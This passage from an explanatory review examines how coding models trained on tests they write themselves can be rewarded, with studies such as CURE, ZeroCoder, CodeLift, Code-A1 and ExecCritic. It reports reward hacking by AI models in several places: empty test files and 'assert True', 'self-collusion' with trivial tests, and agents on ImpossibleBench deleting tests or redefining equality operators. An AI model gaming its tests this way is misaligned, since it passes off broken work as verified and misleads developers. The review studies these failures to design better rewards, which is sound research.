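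Fan and colleagues came close to testing the loop itself. They rewarded three small models for programs that passed tests the models had written, but gave no reward for writing the tests. In one version the untrained model wrote all the tests in advance, and in the other the model wrote new ones as training went on. After 150 training steps, the average coding scores had fallen:

| Model | Before training | Tests written in advance | Tests written during training |
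|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 29.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7 | 31.1 | 32.9 |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much, but none is an improvement. Weak tests probably did more damage than shared misreadings. On one benchmark, 84% of the untrained 7B model's tests had the right expected answer, but a typical test failed on only 6% of slightly altered programs.

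### How a model's motives differ from a programmer's

A model can overlook the 20 kg case or misread the price list much as a programmer can, but the pressure to pass the tests affects the model differently.

A programmer who wants to finish by the afternoon may avoid testing the code around the limit. A model can develop the same habit without any motive, even if it had no tendency to avoid difficult tests at first, because training makes whatever behavior earned the reward more likely.

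Training can also make a trick common even if the model has rarely tried it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven fail the real tests they wrote, and one passes because its test file is empty. The seven failed attempts get advantages of about −0.4, and the one with the empty test file gets +2.6. A programmer who did this once might decide not to repeat it, but training makes the model more likely to do it again.

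In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how a few bad examples affect later training. They trained models on about 15,600 sample answers, only 1.2% of which cheated. Gupta and Joshi report that in the reinforcement learning that followed, two of six models began cheating within 100 steps, and those two models' real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the bad examples also learned to cheat, but their performance only stalled. So the examples seem to have had a clearer effect on how much harm the cheating did than on how many models cheated.

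However, rare tricks don't always spread. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. When the word was "python", one model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. By Gupta and Joshi's account, it ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. But when a phrase was rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers, the models used it less as training went on. By the same logic, empty test files might disappear if the model seldom tries them and its honest attempts usually pass.

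Reputation restrains programmers because colleagues remember who submitted an empty test file, and the carrier's customers complain about wrong prices. The training loop has no equivalent, and the reward is final once the tests have run unless developers add a later check. Egashira and colleagues tried occasional checks by replacing their faulty checker with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate checker one step in ten was enough when the faulty one had only held the model back, but they needed it every second step when the faulty one had made performance collapse. Even then, the models usually kept using the phrase that fooled the faulty checker, but alongside correct reasoning.

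A programmer can't forget the code before writing the tests, but developers can give a model a new conversation that contains only the task. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models detected more faults that way. But a new conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so a misreading that training has strengthened is likely to return. It also doesn't change the reward. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-collusion" for what happens when a single model sees its own code and writes trivial tests for easy rewards.

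### CodeLift keeps the model's test results out of the reward

A model's own tests can be useful in training even if the model isn't rewarded for passing them. In *CodeLift* (October 2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues train agents to fix problems in existing software. An agent edits the code, runs some tests, edits again and submits its work. Hidden tests then check the result. If the agent makes a good change and later breaks something, a single reward at the end can't distinguish the good step from the bad one.

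CodeLift saves a snapshot of the code whenever the agent runs tests, and runs the hidden tests on each snapshot. It ignores snapshots that don't change any hidden test's result. In the standard version, the steps leading to snapshot s receive an advantage of

A = S(s) − b

where S(s) is the snapshot's score on the hidden tests, with more weight on those that fewer attempts pass, and b is the average final score of the other attempts at the same task. If an agent corrects the price at 20 kg and then breaks the invoices, the first step can still earn credit.

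This formula doesn't use the agent's own test results. CodeLift saves the snapshot whether those tests pass or fail, so an agent gains nothing by writing "assert True". The tests don't have to be the agent's own, because CodeLift recognises standard test commands, which may run tests that were already in the software.

Agents trained with CodeLift solved 38.3% of problems on a single attempt on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 35.8% without the snapshots and 34.6% with an ordinary reward for passing every hidden test. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the snapshots added only 0.3 percentage points.

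The hidden tests tie the reward to correct behaviour, but they can also pass wrong solutions. Xu and colleagues trained their main model on tasks from the R2E-Gym collection. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared 485 solutions that had passed tests from this collection with the official fixes, after setting aside identical ones. An AI reviewer judged 26 of the solutions (5.4%) wrong. The solutions came from another project's training data, so the rate may have been different for CodeLift.

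### A model trained on another model's tests

The main possible counterexample to the rule against testing one's own work is a June 2025 paper, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a method called CURE to train a single model to write both programs and tests. They then used the tests from one such model, with 4 billion parameters, to reward a different model with 14 billion. The larger model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests.

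The smaller model had been trained using trusted tests, however. CURE needs no correct programs, but each of its 4,500 training problems came with tests known to be right. The more of these tests a program passed, the more reward it earned. CURE then used the results to set the reward for the model's own tests. A test that accepted every correct program earned a point for each wrong program it rejected. A test that rejected a correct program lost a point for each wrong program it accepted.

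Under this rule, "assert True" earns no reward because it rejects no wrong programs. A test that expects 9 euros at 20 kg loses points if the model has written at least one correct program and some that contain the misreading. But if the trusted tests don't include 20 kg, CURE counts the programs with the misreading as correct and can penalise the test that expects 5 euros.

The researchers derived this rule from a formula that also shows when writing more tests helps. Let p be the share of tests with the right expected answer, a the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

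μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

With enough tests, the correct program will almost certainly score higher if μ is positive, but if μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more certain to score higher. Suppose every test of the parcel program tries 20 kg, and 70% of the tests repeat the misreading. Then p is 0.3, a is 0 and b is 1, so μ is −0.4. If wrong programs passed only 10% of the wrong tests, μ would be +0.23, even though most of the tests would still be wrong.

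In one experiment, b was 9.1% after training with CURE and 14.7% after training with a simpler reward for tests. These figures are far below the 90% in the earlier example, but they cover every kind of wrong test on programming-contest problems. They don't show how often a misreading, once it occurs, appears in both the program and the test.

CURE's result is therefore consistent with the rule for human developers. A separate model, which had learned from trusted tests, wrote the tests that graded the 14-billion-parameter model. This is similar to a company training a tester on marked examples and then having them test somebody else's code. But the result also shows that people don't have to write the tests for every new task.

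### Learning from agreement alone

ZeroCoder comes closer to a counterexample, because it can train a model without any trusted tests or programs. The model writes eight programs and eight tests for each task, and the software runs every program on every test. A selection rule then uses the results to pick a group of programs that appear correct, and those programs earn reward. Tests earn reward for accepting a program from this group and for rejecting altered copies of it.

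The 7-billion-parameter model's average coding score rose from 34.7 to 39.8 with the best of four selection rules. The other three rules produced scores between 35.1 and 36.3. A developer with no trusted answers would have had no reliable way to choose the best rule in advance. When Fan and colleagues used ten tasks with known answers both to readjust the selection rule during training and to provide some of the rewards, the score reached 42.2.

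These gains came from only 150 steps of training. Gupta and Joshi describe research in which models trained for longer on rewards based on their own outputs, such as majority votes. Training eventually collapsed with every such reward, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Code might hold up better, because running a program exposes crashes and contradictions that voting can leave undetected.

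ZeroCoder works when correct programs agree with one another more than faulty ones do. That is plausible when mistakes are scattered, since programs can go wrong in many different ways. But if six of the eight parcel programs wrongly charge 9 euros at 20 kg, and most of the tests expect that price, ZeroCoder is likely to reward those six rather than the two correct ones.

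## Three kinds of independence applied to coding models and their testers

CURE and ZeroCoder each train a single model to write both programs and tests. Developers can also give the tests to a second model, much as a company hires an outside tester, but the second model may not be independent of the first. For human teams, the IEEE standard on verification asks whether the testers understand the problem for themselves, control their own work and have a protected budget. Sion and April adapt these three kinds of independence to coding agents:

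- Technical independence means that the verifier shares none of the builder's conversation, reasoning or files. It may also be a different model.
- Managerial independence means that the software running the builder can't start, configure or stop the verifier.
- Incentive independence, their version of the financial kind, means that the verifier gains nothing from the builder's success.

### What the tester shares with the coder

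A tester model and a coding model may share a conversation, weights, training data and an interpretation of the specification. Starting a new conversation removes only the shared conversation. Training two copies of a model separately makes their weights differ. A model from another company also has different weights, although both companies probably trained on much of the same public text and code. None of these steps guarantees that the tester will read "up to 20 kg" correctly when the coder doesn't.

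In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, one to write a test for a reported bug and the other to repair the bug. The setup has a fair amount of technical independence. The tester works in its own conversation from the bug report and the original code, and never sees the repair. Tao and colleagues point out that the two copies can still misunderstand the report in the same way.

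Code-A1, the method of Wang and colleagues, has much less independence. Its coder and tester also start as copies of one model, but the tester reads each program before writing tests for it. This resembles the carrier's outside testers asking the programmer what "up to" means. However, the training software runs every test input through a program known to be correct and replaces any wrong expected answer with that program's output. If the tester copied 9 euros from the faulty parcel program, the software would change it to 5. The tester can therefore use the code to find weak spots without passing on the code's mistakes. This protection needs a correct program for every task, so it works in training but not for a carrier that doesn't yet have a correct program.

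### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April measured what a new conversation and a different model each add. They used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote a documents and payments service themselves, and had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service and Qwen 3.7-Plus write an equipment-lending service. The three services had 14, 17 and 15 seeded faults respectively. All 46 faults were small edits to correct programs, chosen so that a few visible tests missed them but a hidden set of tests caught them.

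In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program from the specification, along with its own tests. A verifier in a new conversation then wrote tests in two phases. In the first phase it saw the specification but no code. In the second it read the builder's program and could add tests but not change the earlier ones. The verifier was either Claude Sonnet 5.5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After five runs per service, the average shares of seeded faults that the tests detected were:

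| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, new conversation | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, new conversation | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same-model verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The builder had typically implemented a subtle rule correctly without testing it. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognise a repeated request, so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The key must belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder got this right every time, but its tests never caught a fault that tied the key to the session.

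GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens, about 70,000 per run compared with 126,000.

Because the builder's own programs were all correct, the experiment measured only whether tests caught faults that somebody else had planted. The programs' correctness also explains why reading the code didn't make the verifier's tests worse. The same-model verifier caught 93.7% of the faults with only the second phase and 90.6% with only the first. Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing the code did make tests worse, but they showed the models faulty programs.

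The test harness, the software that ran the tests, also had a defect. Some of the verifiers' tests were functions meant to run several times with different inputs, but the harness called them without any inputs, so they crashed on every program. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They had left invalid tests out of the detection figures, so the defect made the verifiers look slightly worse than they were. After they corrected the defect, the same-model verifier caught 221 of 230 faults (46 faults in five runs each), GPT-5.5 caught 200 and the builder caught 196.

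The defect mattered more for deciding whether to release a program. Under a rule that blocked any program with a failing test, the same-model verifier's tests would have rejected 14 of the 15 correct programs. After the correction they would still have rejected eight, mostly because they checked behaviour the specification left open. The builder's own tests would have rejected none. Only 0.7% of the same-model verifier's tests were truly wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release.

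### Different models often make the same mistakes

Research on how often models make the same mistakes gives a more mixed picture of testers from other providers than GPT-5.5's poor result might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

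*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported even closer agreement. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

These figures don't give the chance that a tester will confirm a coder's mistake, because they leave out the cases where the second model is right. If a tester errs on half of the points the coder gets wrong, and 60% of those errors match the coder's, it confirms 30% of the coder's mistakes. Most programs also have many more possible wrong outputs than a multiple-choice question.

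Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs directly. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and let groups of the rest vote on each output. They then calculated how much of the possible benefit the voting achieved:

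effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability alone)

Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the benefit that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% for groups of five from the same model. Changing the model helped much more than taking another sample from the same one, but the programs still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. No pair of models was more reliable than the best single model.

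The researchers' score for shared failures among the programs also rose, from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Much of that rise may only reflect the number of tests, because the score grows with it and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. The rise is therefore weak evidence that models are especially likely to share mistakes like the one at 20 kg.

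When Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with coding agents, most of the shared failures came from one geometry calculation. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. Using coding agents from different companies did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

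Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one especially bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program average.

### Why another provider's model can still do worse

The most direct evidence against Sion and April's result comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They had 37 models solve and check problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured a verifier's usefulness as

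gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 80% of those that a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a closely related model had produced.

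Lu and colleagues' models made many mistakes, so a verifier that made the same ones was at a disadvantage. Sion and April's builder made no mistakes, so their verifiers were compared only on how well they generated test cases. Sharing the builder's misreadings couldn't hurt at that task, and a more capable or more thorough model had the advantage.

A calculation with invented figures shows when each type of verifier is the better choice. Suppose a verifier that uses the same model as the builder catches 90% of faults that come from oversights but only 40% of those that come from misreadings. A verifier from another provider is weaker overall but less likely to share a misreading, so it catches 75% and 70%. If a share m of all faults come from misreadings, the two are equally good when

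0.9(1 − m) + 0.4m = 0.75(1 − m) + 0.7m

which gives m = 1/3. With fewer misreadings than that, the same model in a new conversation catches more faults. In Sion and April's experiment, m was zero.

Tao and colleagues' results also suggest that the tester's ability matters a great deal. An untrained Qwen repair agent fixed 61.2% of bugs without tests, 57.3% with tests from another copy of the same model, and 65.3% with tests from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The change of provider may not explain this gain, because GPT-5.6-sol also fixed more bugs when it used its own tests, written in a separate conversation (85.7%, compared with 81.5% without tests).

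A team can also pool tests from several models. *Coding Triangle* found that tests from one model tended to resemble each other, and that combining several models' tests caught a wider range of errors. Pooling would have added little in Sion and April's experiment, because GPT-5.5 did not do better than the same-model verifier on any of the 46 faults. It should be more useful when the coder is likely to misread the task.

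### Who controls the tests

Sion and April's experiment didn't vary managerial independence, which depends on who writes, keeps and runs the tests, and who decides when the work is finished. An ordinary coding agent may do all of this itself, so it can choose its own checks, change them, or submit its work without running any.

Tao and colleagues give most of this control to a harness that neither agent can change. The tester gets up to five attempts to submit a test, and the harness checks that each one runs and fails on the original code. The harness then freezes the first acceptable test, and the repair agent may change only the program. Whenever the agent proposes a repair, the harness applies it to a clean copy of the code and runs the test. If the test passes, the harness ends the session and submits the repair. If it fails, the agent can revise the repair up to five times. The agent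 can also submit a repair that fails the test if it judges the test to be wrong, so a bad test can't permanently block a good repair. In training, a repair that changes the tests gets no reward.

A setup lacks managerial independence if the reward comes from test files that the coding agent can edit. For the parcel program, the agent would earn the same reward for correcting the comparison, changing the expected price to 9 euros or deleting the test. Sion and April cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents deleted tests, and others redefined basic operators, such as the one that checks whether two values are equal.

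The software that controls the tests can also manage them poorly. Code-A1 keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that the coder's programs have failed and reuses them when the same task comes up, but it removes a test once the coder passes it. If the coder later repeats the mistake, it will go undetected until the tester happens to write a similar test.

### Tests the coder never sees

When developers train a model, held-out tests serve the same role as the certification team's tests in Cleanroom, but developers have to decide how much to reveal about them. They might show the model a test's code, only the error message from a failed run, or only the resulting reward.

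Tao and colleagues used an intermediate arrangement to train their repair agent. For each task they chose one of the official tests, which come from outside the training loop, and showed the agent the output from running it but not the test itself. The reward also depended on the rest of the official tests:

| Result of the final repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the chosen test | 0.1 |
| Passes it but fails another official test | 0.2 |
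| Passes all official tests after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes all official tests at the first attempt | 1.5 |

If the agent writes code that handles only the chosen test, it gains just 0.1 more than if it fails that test. The bonus for immediate success discourages the agent from submitting a careless first attempt and waiting for feedback. The trained agent fixed 68.3% of bugs at the first attempt with the bonus and 66.4% without it.

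Tests that the model never sees can still influence it through the reward. If the tests for a task all use light parcels, training rewards programs that price light parcels correctly, even if they misprice a 20 kg parcel. Cleanroom's certification team drew new tests at random for each version of a program, whereas developers of coding models often reuse the same tests throughout training. Wang and colleagues note that even carefully built collections typically have only three to five tests per problem, too few to reliably distinguish a correct program from one that handles only common inputs.

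For this reason, developers also need tests that they don't use in training. Tao and colleagues trained their agents on one collection of bugs, SWE-ReBench, and tested them on another, SWE-bench Verified.

### What the tester earns reward for

The tester's reward is the counterpart of a human tester's pay. Code-A1 gives half of the tester's reward for valid tests and half for tests that the coder fails. For a task with no earlier failures on record, the two rewards are

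tester's reward = ½ × share of valid tests + ½ × (1 − pass rate)

coder's reward = pass rate

Suppose the coder's program contains a fault. The tester earns ½ for an easy, valid test that the program passes and 1 for a valid test that exposes the fault, so a separate tester learns to look for the fault. But if one model did both jobs and training added the coder's and tester's rewards, the model would earn 1½ with the easy test and only 1 with the test that exposes the fault. It would earn more by not exposing its own fault, so this arrangement lacks incentive independence even though half of the tester's reward is for failures.

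A separate tester can also learn bad habits if the reward is too simple. Suppose four testers each write one test for the faulty parcel program, which charges 9 euros at 20 kg. The table compares two simple rewards with those from ExecCritic and ATGen, a method for training a model to write tests for faulty programs (Li, Dai and colleagues, *ATGEN*, 2025). In the table, a test earns one ATGen point for a correct expected answer and one for exposing the fault.

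| Test | Failures only | Agreement only | ATGen | ExecCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg costs 7 euros | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 kg costs 5 euros | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 kg costs 9 euros | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 kg costs 5 euros | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 to 1 |

A tester rewarded only for failures would learn to write tests that expect absurd prices, because such tests fail on every program, including correct ones. Writing such tests is easier than finding real faults, much as splitting one bug into three reports is easier than finding three bugs. A tester rewarded only for agreement would learn to write the same empty or copied tests as a model that grades itself.

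ATGen checks each expected answer against a program known to be correct and rewards the tester for exposing a fault only if that answer is right, so absurd prices and copied mistakes earn no reward. Li and colleagues also made the faulty programs harder as training went on. When the tester could already expose a program's fault, they had a coding model make more attempts at the task and picked one that passed the tester's latest test but was still wrong. On programs it hadn't seen in training, the 7-billion-parameter tester exposed the fault with a correct test 37% of the time, up from 14% before training.

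Li and colleagues also trained versions without the harder programs to compare different rewards:

| What earned reward | Right expected answer | Input that triggers the fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and revealing inputs, separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only tests with both | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Right answers, with more for tests with both | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

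About 30% of each tester's tests were useful. A separate reward for inputs that reveal faults made the tester better at finding such inputs but worse at working out the correct output, probably because the outputs for unusual inputs are harder to calculate. If a known-correct program supplied the expected outputs, as in Code-A1, the tester with this reward would be the most useful of the three, since its inputs triggered the fault 63% of the time.

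ATGen still gives some reward for a correct test of a 5 kg parcel, so a tester can learn to write easy tests when faults are too hard to expose. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they had the coding model plant subtle faults instead of using the mistakes it made naturally. The tester's expected answers were right slightly more often (76.3%, compared with 74.1%), but it exposed fewer faults (32.7%, compared with 36.2%).

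ExecCritic gives no reward for easy tests. To earn anything above zero, a test must fail on the original code and pass on the official repair. The size of the reward then depends on how well the test sorts up to eight other repairs, which the official tests have already marked as correct or wrong:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct repairs that pass + share of wrong repairs that fail)

A perfect score earns 1, a score of at least 0.8 earns 0.5, and anything lower earns 0.2. Suppose half of the wrong repairs correctly charge 5 euros at 20 kg but also charge 5 euros at 20.001 kg, where the price should be 9 euros. A test that tries only 20 kg accepts all the correct repairs and rejects half of the wrong ones, so it scores 0.75 and earns 0.2. If the tester adds a check at 20.001 kg, the test also rejects the remaining wrong repairs and earns 1.

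After training, there is no official repair to check the tester's tests against. The harness then accepts any test that fails on the original code, which would include one that expects 7 euros at 20 kg. The untrained Qwen tester's tests failed on the original code and passed on the official repair for only 22% of bugs, which probably explains why they made the repair agent worse. Training raised that share to 62%. With the trained tester's tests, the trained repair agent fixed 72.6% of bugs, compared with 68.3% without tests and 77.6% with official ones.
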